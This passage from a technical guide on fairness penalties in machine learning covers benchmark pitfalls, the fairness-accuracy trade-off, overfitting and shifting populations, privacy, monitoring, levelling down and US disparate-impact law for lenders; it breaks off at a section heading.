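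Ordinary models also vary in how unfair they are. Lin and Booth's ordinary model had a parity gap of 0.089 between men and women on Adult, while Han and colleagues' had 0.167. A method that reaches 0.06 closes a third of the first gap and almost two thirds of the second.

A new method looks good when it is compared with weak ones. One of the methods in Lin and Booth's comparison, which balances the classes with artificial records, was 56% accurate on Adult, while predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate. A builder who reads a comparison should check that every method in it beats such a constant prediction, and that the older methods were tuned as carefully as the new one.

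#### Old and unsuitable data

Adult describes incomes in 1994. Cruz and Hardt used ACSIncome, a similar task with 1.6 million records from 2018. In Han and colleagues' version of ACSIncome, an ordinary model had a parity gap of 0.091 between men and women, about half the gap on Adult. Because this gap is smaller, results from Adult may overstate both the benefit of a penalty and the accuracy lost by using it.

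Cruz and Hardt chose not to use COMPAS or German Credit. Other researchers had found measurement errors in COMPAS and features that reveal the outcome. The German records date from 1973 to 1975, and their coding makes it impossible to recover each customer's sex. Fairness results for men and women on that dataset, including those for the Rényi penalty with sex and marital status, therefore use unreliable group labels.

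Some datasets have almost no unfairness to remove. When Han and colleagues trained ordinary models, the parity gap between racial groups was 0.1 percentage points for predicting who had moved house and 1.4 points for predicting employment. They recommend against using these tasks to test fairness methods, since almost any method will appear to achieve fairness on them without losing accuracy.

#### Single runs

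Fairness measures vary more between runs than accuracy does. Han and colleagues trained ten ordinary models on COMPAS with different splits and seeds, and found a mean accuracy of 67.1% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and a mean parity gap of 16.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The difference between the gaps of two such models picked at random has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. About one time in five, the second model's gap would be smaller than the first's by at least 3.9 points, the improvement in Lin and Booth's table. A researcher who trained each model only once could therefore report that improvement even if the penalty had no effect.

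Averaging over several runs solves this problem, unless the researcher compares the new method's best run with its competitors' averages.

### Whether the trade-off is real

Every loss of accuracy reported so far is measured against the recorded labels. By that measure, enforcing a fairness limit must reduce accuracy whenever the most accurate rule breaks the limit, and Zhao and Gordon's bound gives a minimum for the total error under parity. Researchers who dispute the trade-off mostly accept this, but question whether the recorded labels are the right standard or whether the loss is large enough to matter.

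#### Worse information about one group

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are correct but the features describe one group less well. A test score, for example, may reflect ability less closely among people who had fewer chances to prepare. The two classes then overlap more in that group, so even the best classifier makes more mistakes there.

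Suppose half of each group repays, and a score has a normal distribution with variance 1 among repayers and among defaulters. Repayers average 4 in both groups, while defaulters average 0 in A and 1 in B. The most accurate cut-off for A is 2, which accepts 97.7% of its repayers and misclassifies 2.3% of the group. For B we get:

| Group B | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
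| Most accurate cut-off, 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Same cut-off as A, 2 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Cut-off of 2, if B's defaulters averaged 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Equal opportunity requires accepting the same share of repayers in each group. Lowering B's cut-off to 2 achieves this but raises errors in B by 2.4 points. If the score described B as well as it describes A, however, a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues prove that distributions on which fairness and accuracy agree in this way always exist in their setting, and conclude that accuracy should be measured on them.

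They measure the overlap with Chernoff information, which describes how small the best classifier's error can be. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it is the squared distance between their averages, divided by 8, which gives 2 for A and 1.125 for B here. Whenever the two groups differ in Chernoff information, imposing equal opportunity on the most accurate classifiers worsens the error bound for at least one group.

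The theorem proves that an ideal distribution exists, but not that it describes the applicants. A lender who uses the cut-off of 2 today will still lend to 15.9% of the people in B who will default. By this argument, the loss of accuracy is real as long as the features stay the same. Dutta and colleagues propose collecting more features, and they derive a condition under which these make the classes easier to separate.

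#### Wrong labels

If the labels are biased, measured accuracy may fall even when true accuracy does not. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group are good payers, but the records wrongly list 20 of the good payers in B as defaulters. The records then show 50 good payers in A and 30 in B, as the flawless lender's records do.

| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone recorded as a good payer | 100% | 90% |
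| Parity, also accepts the 20 wrongly listed people | 90% | 100% |
| Parity, also accepts 20 recorded defaulters in B at random | 90% | 86% |

Measured against the records, both parity models lose ten points of accuracy. In fact, one is perfect, and the other is less accurate than the unfair model because most of the extra people it accepts are real defaulters. Nobody could tell which is which from the records alone. The penalty improves true accuracy only if the features still distinguish the wrongly listed people from real defaulters and parity is close to the true pattern. If the groups really repaid at different rates, forcing equal acceptance would add new errors.

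Han and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be biased, citing Michael Wick and others (2019). To reduce the problem, they report two performance measures besides accuracy, but both depend on the same labels and so have the same bias. To find out whether a particular dataset's labels are biased, somebody has to check a sample of them against better evidence, such as the payment history behind a recorded default.

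#### Costs too small to matter

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, accept the recorded outcomes and find that the loss of accuracy from fairness is negligible in practice. They studied problems in which an agency decides who receives a limited resource. One of their earlier projects, for example, offered social services in Los Angeles to keep people out of jail. The result held across several policy areas, for different amounts of the resource, over time, and for protected groups of different sizes.

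This is compatible with the bounds, since fairness reduces accuracy only slightly when many people have scores close to the cut-off. That may well be the case for an agency that can help only a small share of the people in need. The finding may not hold for problems where almost nobody is near the cut-off, or for a lender who needs exact demographic parity between groups with very different repayment rates.

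#### The framing itself

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to how researchers pose the question. They identify four assumptions that this research often leaves unstated: that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality adequately models fairness, that one can measure both without regard to history, and that collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. They argue that work based on these assumptions can produce new unfairness despite its aims.

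The objection to measuring without regard to history affects a penalised model most directly. In the example with wrong labels, the accuracy column is meaningless until someone finds out how the records were produced, and no choice of λ can replace that inquiry. The objection to collecting more data conflicts with Dutta and colleagues' remedy. In their model, more features about group B would reduce the errors made on that group, but people in B would have to give up more personal information than people in A to be judged equally well.

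## Whether the fairness holds on new data

A model can stay within a limit on the parity gap in its training records and exceed the limit with next year's applicants. There are three common causes, with different signs and different remedies:

| Cause | Sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | The gap varies in both directions between test samples from the same period | More test records |
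| Overfitting | The gap is small in training but larger on fresh records from the same period | Stronger regularisation, more training records |
| A changed population | The gap is steady on records from the training period but different on later ones | Newer data, retraining |

### Sampling error

For two groups with n_A and n_B test records, a difference between two rates has a 95% margin of error of

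$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

In the adversarial experiment on Adult, the debiased model correctly identified 55.4% of the 590 high-income women and 56.5% of the 3,256 high-income men. The margin of error on the gap between these rates is ±4.4 points, so the true gap could be anything from 5.5 points in favour of men to 3.3 in favour of women. Reducing the margin to one point would require a test set about 19 times as large, or some 300,000 people.

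The parity gap is easier to measure because it is calculated from everyone in the test set, and its margin for the same model is ±1.2 points. A builder who chooses equalised odds therefore needs several times as much test data to check the result as precisely.

Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller. Suppose a test set has eight subgroups by sex and race, each with 50 high earners, and in the long run the model correctly identifies 55% of the high earners in every subgroup. On this test set, the rates for the best and worst subgroups will still differ by about 20 percentage points on average, through chance alone. The gap measured between small subgroups, whether large or modest, is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is fair.

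No finite test set can show that a gap is exactly zero. A builder should therefore report the interval for the gap and claim only that the gap is below the interval's far end, which is 5.5 points for the debiased Adult model.

### What theory promises about new records

A larger test set gives a better measurement, but the model may have become fair only on the records it was trained on. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, set out to limit how much worse the dependence can be in the population. For any f-divergence D, they prove that with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

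$$D\;\le\;\hat D_n+a\,\widehat{\text{MMD}}_n+c\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}$$

The first term on the right is the dependence estimated from n records. To estimate it, the program calculates how much more or less common each combination of decision and group would be if the two were independent. The second term measures the error in those ratios using the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance mentioned earlier. The last term accounts for sampling error, and c depends on the divergence and on how extreme the ratios can be.

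For the lender's table and mutual information, c is about 1.17. At 95% confidence, the last term is 0.20 nats for 200 applicants and 0.016 nats for 32,561, the size of the main Adult file. The dependence itself is only 0.021 nats. Reducing the term to 0.002 nats would take about two million records. The actual sampling error is much smaller than this worst-case figure, so the bound is more useful for its rate, 1/√n, than for its size.

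The proof also has a gap. It treats the classifier as fixed before the records are drawn, but Fukuchi and Sakuma apply the result to a classifier trained on those records. This requires an extra term for the model's flexibility, which their 2014 bound for one particular measure included. Without that term, the formula is reliable only on records not used in training.

A model flexible enough to memorise individual applicants can close a gap in acceptance rates on the training data without narrowing it on new data. Suppose a network would accept 50% of 1,000 training applicants in group A and 30% of 1,000 in group B. It could bring the training gap to zero by memorising 200 of the refused applicants in group B and accepting them. The gap among new applicants would still be about 20 percentage points.

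Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, include this effect in a bound on the expected increase in the parity gap from training records to a new sample of the same size. The simplest version is

$$\text{increase}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac n2\;E\!\left[\Big(\frac1{n_A+2}+\frac1{n_B+2}\Big)^{2}\right] I(W;V)}$$

I(W; V) is the mutual information between the trained weights, W, and the features and group labels of the training records, V. It is large when the weights reveal a lot about who was in the training data. V leaves out the outcomes, Y, because demographic parity does not use them. For 1,000 records, the bound is about 0.09√I(W; V) if the groups are the same size and 0.45√I(W; V) if one of them has 50 members. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the number of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome.

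In Laakom and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, ordinary training and all the penalties they tried gave a larger gap on test records than in training, especially with few records. Some penalties doubled the increase. They then drew half of each batch from each group. With 2,500 training records and sex as the sensitive attribute, the test gap changed as follows:

| Penalty | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
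|---|---|---|
| Smoothed parity gap | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.136 | 0.126 |

With just 250 records, the smoothed gap's result improved only from 0.056 to 0.042. Balancing takes little extra work and is worth trying, but these figures don't prove that it reduces overfitting. They measure the gap on test data, not how much the gap grows from training to test, and balanced batches also give the penalty a more accurate estimate during training.

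### Large networks

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, gave the best-known warning about overfitted fairness. They trained a network to detect five conditions in 223,413 chest X-rays, with penalties meant to make it equally good for men and women. The table gives the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions:

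| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a large network less fair on new data. But the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them of women. If 15 of those women had a given condition, the margin of error on their AUC would be about ±0.14. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, all the fairness gaps are tiny, with or without a penalty. The experiment does show that the unpenalised network, with an AUC of 0.95 in training and 0.75 in validation, fit its training images so well that the penalties had almost no training gap to reduce.

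Their face recognition results are stronger. A penalty on the difference in loss made accuracy more equal on the training photographs but left the gap between men and women nearly unchanged on new ones. Forcing the network to separate women's faces more widely cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people the network had already seen, but raised it from 4.2 points to 8.1 on 1,000 people it had never seen. When records come in clusters, such as several loans to one customer, the builder should therefore put all of a person's records in either the training data or the test data.

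Applying the penalty to held-out data instead did not help. The average test gap in the X-ray task was then between 0.054 and 0.091, again on 234 images.

#### What later work corrected

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) explains why an equal opportunity penalty stops working once a network classifies every training record correctly. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 1 on the training data, so the penalty is zero and has no further effect, even if the groups' rates differ on new records. A demographic parity penalty doesn't have this problem, because a perfect classifier still has a parity gap when the groups' base rates differ.

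One test of MinDiff, the kernel-based penalty, used the CelebA photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. In a small network, a λ of 1.5 cut the gap between the miss rates for blond men and blond women from 49 percentage points to 37. In a network about 13 times as wide, which could fit the training photographs perfectly, the gap only fell from 43 points to 42.

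Ordinary regularisation restored much of the penalty's benefit. To compare networks at the same level of fairness, Veldanda and colleagues set a separate threshold for each sex so that the gap was at most 10 points. The wide network's error rate was then 5.8% without the penalty and 6.1% with it. Adding either early stopping or flooding to the penalised network lowered its error rate to 4.7%. Flooding replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b so that training never drives it below b. The unpenalised network had neither, so some of the gain may come from the regularisation alone. Flooding helped little on a second dataset, where early stopping and weight decay worked better.

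Stopping training early when the ordinary validation loss began to rise gave the 4.7%, while stopping based on the sum of loss and penalty gave 6.8%. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) offers another remedy for overfitted fairness, applying the fairness training only to the network's last layer.

So the warning applies to error-based penalties in networks that fit their training data perfectly. It is much weaker for a parity penalty, a small model or a well-regularised network.

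### A changed population

Even a perfectly measured and well-regularised model can become unfair when its applicants change, and no amount of data from before the change would show this in advance. In the example with uniform scores, thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B accept half of each group. If repayment probabilities in B later rise by 0.1, the same thresholds accept 62.5% of B and still 50% of A.

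Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, build possible changes into the penalty. Their basic method extends FERMI's trick of turning the penalty into a sum over people. Any of the usual convex functions f can be written as

$$f(t)=\max_A\,[A\,t-f^*(A)],\qquad f^*(A)=\max_w\,[A\,w-f(w)]$$

and so, in the notation used for FERMI,

$$D_f=\max_A\sum_{j,r}\big[A_{jr}\,p_{jr}-f^*(A_{jr})\,p_j\,p_r\big]$$

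For the chi-squared divergence, f*(A) is A + A²/4. In the lender's table, the best A for accepted members of group A is 0.5. That cell contributes 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5625 × 0.20 = 0.0125, which equals (p − q)²/q. As with FERMI, a batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient for the current A.

On the Adult dataset, with four groups defined by sex and race, f-FERM performed consistently with full batches and batches of 64, 8 and 2, while the competing methods got much worse with small batches. With a single binary sensitive attribute, the choice of divergence made no significant difference, though it changed the useful range of λ, which ran up to 50 for one divergence and 300 for another. Beyond that range, the model gave everyone the same prediction.

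#### Penalising the worst nearby table

The robust version replaces the dependence in the training table with the strongest dependence in any table close to it. If each cell of the lender's table can change by up to 0.01, the acceptance rates could become 52% and 28%, and the gap could grow from 20 points to 24.

Finding the worst table exactly is hard when the model is a neural network, so Baharlouei and colleagues offer two approximations. For small changes to the table, they penalise how steeply the divergence rises as the table changes. For larger changes, they add δ to every observed share p, up to a maximum of 1, and subtract δ from every share q expected under independence, down to a minimum of 0.

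The second approximation is crude because the altered shares no longer add up to 1. With δ = 0.01 and mutual information, the lender's penalty rises from 0.021 to 0.104, but even a model with exact parity would have a penalty of 0.083. Most of the increase is therefore a constant that training can't remove.

They trained both versions on census data from California or Texas, with a parity gap of 0.02 in training, and then tested them in all 50 states. The version for larger changes kept the gap smallest, the version for small changes was more accurate, and both had better trade-offs than the rival methods. However, they chose λ and δ using 5% of the data from the target states, which a lender entering a new market may not have. The published ranges also cover only the middle half of the states, so they leave out the states with the largest gaps.

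Frances Ding and others had already found in 2021 that group thresholds chosen in one state did not give fair income predictions in another.

### Missing, guessed and private attributes

All these measurements assume that the recorded group is correct. Suppose the groups are equal in size and a share e of the records, chosen at random, list the wrong group. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two, and the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. If 20% of the records are wrong, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.12, and a model whose measured gap just meets a limit of 0.05 has a true gap of about 0.083.

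Baharlouei and colleagues switched the recorded sex of between 1% and 20% of people in the Adult dataset and compared models that were all 80% accurate. Both robust versions had smaller parity gaps on the test data than the other methods, and the version designed for small changes did best.

Errors in guessed attributes are harder to correct because they aren't random. If a lender infers race from the home address, it compares districts and misses any difference in how it treats people of different races within a district. A builder who has to guess should collect the true attribute for a random sample of applicants and measure the gap on that sample.

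Missing sensitive attributes can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose 20% of the applicants in each group don't state their membership, and the lender accepts half of the applicants in each group who do. If it also accepts everyone in A who didn't state their membership and rejects everyone in B who didn't, the true acceptance rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. FERMI's test with hidden labels did not cover this case.

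#### Differential privacy

People may be more willing to state their group if nobody can recover their answer from the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one person. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, add noise to both of FERMI's updates, the one for the model and the one for its table W. Their guarantee covers the sensitive attribute alone, though the method extends to all the features. The variance of the noise needed for W is proportional to

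$$\frac{T\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,n^2\,\rho}$$

where T is the number of training steps and ρ is the smallest group's share of the records. Halving ε quadruples the variance, and so does halving the number of records. A smallest group of 5% needs ten times the variance of one with 50%, so privacy costs most where the data are already thin. They prove that training approaches a stationary point and report better trade-offs than earlier private methods at every privacy level. They also cite a proof that exact fairness can be impossible for a private method with useful accuracy.

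An organisation can instead release synthetic records that imitate the real ones and have the same kind of privacy guarantee. Anyone can train a model on them, with or without a fairness method, and the guarantee still holds. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested this on Adult, COMPAS, census incomes from Utah and a simulated dataset. Training on the synthetic records could lower both accuracy and fairness, and fairness methods recovered part of the loss.

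Adjusting decisions after training gave the most stable results across privacy levels, with good fairness and competitive accuracy. Reweighting the records before training also improved fairness reliably but often lowered accuracy. Methods that act during training, especially the reductions method of Agarwal and others, kept accuracy close to that of a model without a fairness method but reduced the gaps less. This is probably because these methods fit the synthetic table, whose noise distorts the relation between group and outcome. Someone with only synthetic data should therefore compare a penalty with adjusting decisions after training, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi prefer, if the group is known when decisions are made.

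### A monitoring routine

How often a lender checks the parity gap should depend on how many decisions it makes. With acceptance rates near one half, about 2,100 new decisions per group give a margin of ±3 percentage points on the gap. A lender that makes this many decisions every month can check monthly, while a smaller one has to check less often or accept a wider margin.

| Recompute | When | Investigate if |
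|---|---|---|
| Share of missing group records, and the mix of applicants | Monthly | Either changes sharply |
| Acceptance rates and score distributions by group | Every 2,100 decisions per group | The gap exceeds the limit by more than three standard errors |
| True and false positive rates, and accuracy, by group | When enough loans have been repaid or defaulted | A gap exceeds its limit by the same margin, or accuracy falls |
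| All of these for combined subgroups | Yearly, on pooled data | The same subgroup is behind two years running |

A trigger of three standard errors causes fewer false alarms than the usual 1.96. If the true gap is exactly at the limit, twelve monthly checks would raise at least one alarm in 26% of years at 1.96, but in under 2% at three. With the stricter trigger, however, a monthly check will often miss a gap less than 4.6 points above the limit. Pooling four months of data halves that margin to 2.3 points and catches slower changes.

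Error rates are harder to check because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate how many would have by lending to a small random sample of them, though some will default.

After an alarm, the lender should find the cause before retraining the model. If the group records have changed, the lender should repair them first. If the scores still predict repayment well in each group but the mix of applicants has changed, a new threshold or penalty weight may be enough. The lender should retrain if the scores have become less accurate or if new settings can't bring the gap within the limit. Retraining every time the gap slightly exceeds the limit would mostly replace one random gap with another, since the gap can differ by several points between models trained on the same data. Before a new model replaces the old one, it should pass the same checks on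 the most recent records, which should be kept out of its training.

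## Who gains, who loses and what the law allows

A lender that monitors the parity gap can tell whether it is within the limit, but not who gained and who lost when it closed. Refusing more people from one group narrows a gap just as well as accepting more from the other. In the example with uniform scores, a threshold of 0.5 for everyone accepts 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, there are at least four ways to get from there to exact parity:

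| Rule | Accepted in each group | Loans lost in A (would have repaid) | Loans gained in B (would repay) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's threshold to 0.7 | 37.5% | 250 (150) | 0 | 68.75% |
| Lower B's threshold to 0.3 | 62.5% | 0 | 250 (100) | 68.75% |
| Move both, to 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% | 125 (69) | 125 (56) | 70% |
| Attribute-blind, using only the score | 50% | 125 (106) | 125 (19) | 62.5% |

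The last two rules have the same acceptance rates, but one takes loans away from people in A whose chance of repaying was close to 50%, and the other takes them away from people with an 80% to 90% chance.

To find out which route a real model took, the builder can run the ordinary and penalised models on the same test records and count how many decisions changed in each direction, for each group and true outcome. The rates show only the net change, so an increase of 100 acceptances in B could be 100 gains, or 150 gains and 50 losses. Some changes will be noise, which the builder can estimate by comparing the ordinary model with a second one trained with a different seed.

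### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for equality that comes from making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Its example is an imagined lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients finds more of their cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once the hospital can't accept any more false alarms, the only way left to close the gap is to miss more cancers in white patients, and a penalty on the gap favours a model that does so.

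The most accurate way to reach parity also usually takes favourable decisions from one group and gives them to the other, because both groups have people close to the threshold, and changing their decisions reduces accuracy least. In the table, moving both thresholds loses half as much accuracy as moving only B's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn on Adult and AIF360 on German Credit. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. They also cite Dominik Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Papers rarely show this because they report only the difference between two rates. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial experiment on Adult is an exception, because its published confusion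 matrices show the levelling down described earlier.

Philosophers have argued about levelling down for decades. Someone who values equality alone has to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people do better. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that Jackson, Mississippi, could close its swimming pools instead of integrating them, which left Black and white residents equally without public pools.

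Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a larger purpose. A college that spends heavily on men's sports may have to cut that budget to treat women equally. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay residents saw this as support. A builder who picks the most accurate model within a limit on the gap rarely has such a reason.

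#### Minimum rates

Their alternative is to set a minimum for every group, such as a lowest acceptable acceptance rate or true positive rate, and drop the requirement that the groups be equal. They enforce it by adjusting each group's threshold, but it can also be written as a penalty. With r_g for group g's acceptance rate and m for the minimum, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_g \max(0,\;m-r_g)$$

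Lowering the rate of a group that is already above the minimum does not reduce this penalty. In the uniform example with m = 50% and λ of at least 0.1, B's threshold falls to 0.4 and A's stays at 0.5. Accuracy is 70.6%, higher than under parity, but a gap of 12.5 points remains. Raising m to 62.5% and λ to at least 0.2 gives the second row of the table.

On the Adult training records, Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern. As they raised the minimum, women's acceptance rate climbed to the men's rate, and then both rose. For a given gap between the two rates, raising the minimum usually reduced accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint did. They did not report results on test records, where they expected more noise.

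This proposal faces good objections. The second row of the table needs 25% more loans than before, so if the lender has money for only 1,000, each extra loan to B has to come from A. By Mittelstadt and colleagues' own definition that isn't levelling down, because B's gain depends on A's loss. The extra loans may also hurt the people who get them, since 150 of the 250 new borrowers in B would default. Somebody also has to choose m, which Mittelstadt and colleagues see as an advantage because it makes people discuss how much harm is acceptable instead of leaving the answer to the optimiser.

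### Reordering people within a group

A penalised model that doesn't see the group can also lead a lender to refuse one member of the group it meant to help while accepting another who is less likely to repay. The attribute-blind rule derived earlier raises the threshold for people whose features suggest A and lowers it for people whose features suggest B. With equal groups and λ = 0.1, a woman in B whose features give her an 80% chance of being in A faces a threshold of 0.56, while another woman in B, with a 30% chance, faces 0.46. If their repayment probabilities are 0.55 and 0.48, the lender refuses the first and accepts the second.

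Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, used artificial hiring data to show that a fairness constraint can make a classifier favour an irrelevant trait associated with sex. The employer had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience while women averaged 5. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but longer on average among women. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier with Zafar's covariance constraint, without giving it sex as an input. It nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. The classifier rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and selected several long-haired men with too little experience.

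Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). The constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose features resembled the men's.

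| Method | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 71.4% |
| Zafar's constraint, attribute-blind | 77.6% |
| Group thresholds, same accuracy | 78.3% |
| Group thresholds, less than one point lower accuracy | about 100% |

The difference between 77.6% and 78.3% is trivial. It matters more that Zafar's method could not exceed 77.6% on these data, while thresholds could reach any target. Results on public datasets were similar. On Adult, Zafar's method left the ratio at 29%, slightly below the ordinary model's 31%, while thresholds with the same accuracy reached 53%.

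Another penalty might do better than Zafar's, but no attribute-blind rule can be more accurate than the ideal group thresholds derived earlier. Those thresholds also preserve the order of scores within each group, and the lender can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place.

### What equal rates leave out

#### Calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 60% of people with a score of 0.6 repay, and likewise for other scores. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, the share of its members who repay. So when base rates differ, a penalty that equalises average scores breaks calibration in at least one group.

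In the unprocessing example, where the penalty shifted every score by 0.1, a score of 0.5 means a 60% chance of repayment in A and a 40% chance in B. A bank that set interest rates from this score would overcharge A and undercharge B. Lipton and colleagues similarly complain that nobody knows what a penalised model's outputs mean. A lender that also needs probabilities should keep the ordinary model for those and use the penalised one only for lending decisions.

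Equalised odds runs into a related conflict. Let b be a group's base rate and v the share of accepted people who repay. Accepted repayers make up b × TPR of the group and accepted defaulters (1 − b) × FPR, and the ratio between them is v to 1 − v, so

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times\text{TPR}$$

If 80% of accepted applicants in each group repay and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.7, base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 imply false positive rates of 0.26 and 0.12. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in a study of COMPAS. It explains how a high-risk label could mean roughly the same risk for black and white defendants even though their false positive rates differed widely.

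#### Similar people

Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2012 that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar predictions. Parity can violate this. With thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the lender refuses someone in A with a score of 0.55 and accepts someone in B with 0.45. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the scores are accurate. If the records understate how well people in B repay, the two applicants may be equally good risks. Somebody has to decide what counts as similar, since it can't be determined from the training data.

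#### Whether the definition fits

Mittelstadt and colleagues match each criterion to the harm that matters most in a decision:

| Criterion | Suits decisions where | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Past records are probably prejudiced and people don't agree on the true outcome | Hiring, loans |
| Equal opportunity | The outcome is clear and missed cases do most of the harm | Cancer screening |
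| Equal false positive rates | The outcome is clear and false alarms do most of the harm | Police mistaking a passer-by for a wanted person |
| Equalised odds | Both errors do serious harm and can't be compared | Risky surgery |

The table is a starting point. Its entry for loans is debatable, because repayment is a fairly clear outcome even if past lenders were prejudiced. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues against choosing a model by any such measure alone. A gap between groups does not show what caused it, and closing it through a proxy such as hair length may make the injustice behind it worse.

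### The law in the United States

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, or deliberately using a proxy for one. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group disproportionately and has no legitimate justification. A dependence penalty lowers the risk of a disparate-impact claim, but using the attribute to apply the penalty may lead to a disparate-treatment claim.

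Whether disparate impact is unlawful depends on the statute:

| Law | Covers | Disparate-impact claims in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Allowed (Supreme Court, 1971) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Older workers | Allowed (Supreme Court, 2005) |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | Allowed (Supreme Court, 2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | All credit | Regulator says no; Supreme Court has not ruled |
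| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes with federal funding | Several departments have removed them from their rules |

#### Federal changes since 2025

In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI rules that December and will no longer investigate such claims, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The Commerce Department followed in April 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026), and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. The health department's rule took effect in July, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

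The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the change that matters most to lenders. Since the 1970s its Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule the CFPB issued in April, deletes the test and states that the ECOA does not recognise it. The CFPB argues that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and, unlike the employment and housing laws, never mentions effects. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, under which courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and a ruling by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that the ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

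The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it, but it applies until a court decides. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. Lenders still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other credit under some state laws. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) cites New Jersey's law.

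Where the law still recognises disparate impact, a trade-off curve can become evidence. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that met its needs with less disparate impact. An employer whose own tests show that a small λ halves the gap between groups and lowers accuracy by one point would have to explain why it didn't use that model.

#### Using the attribute only in training

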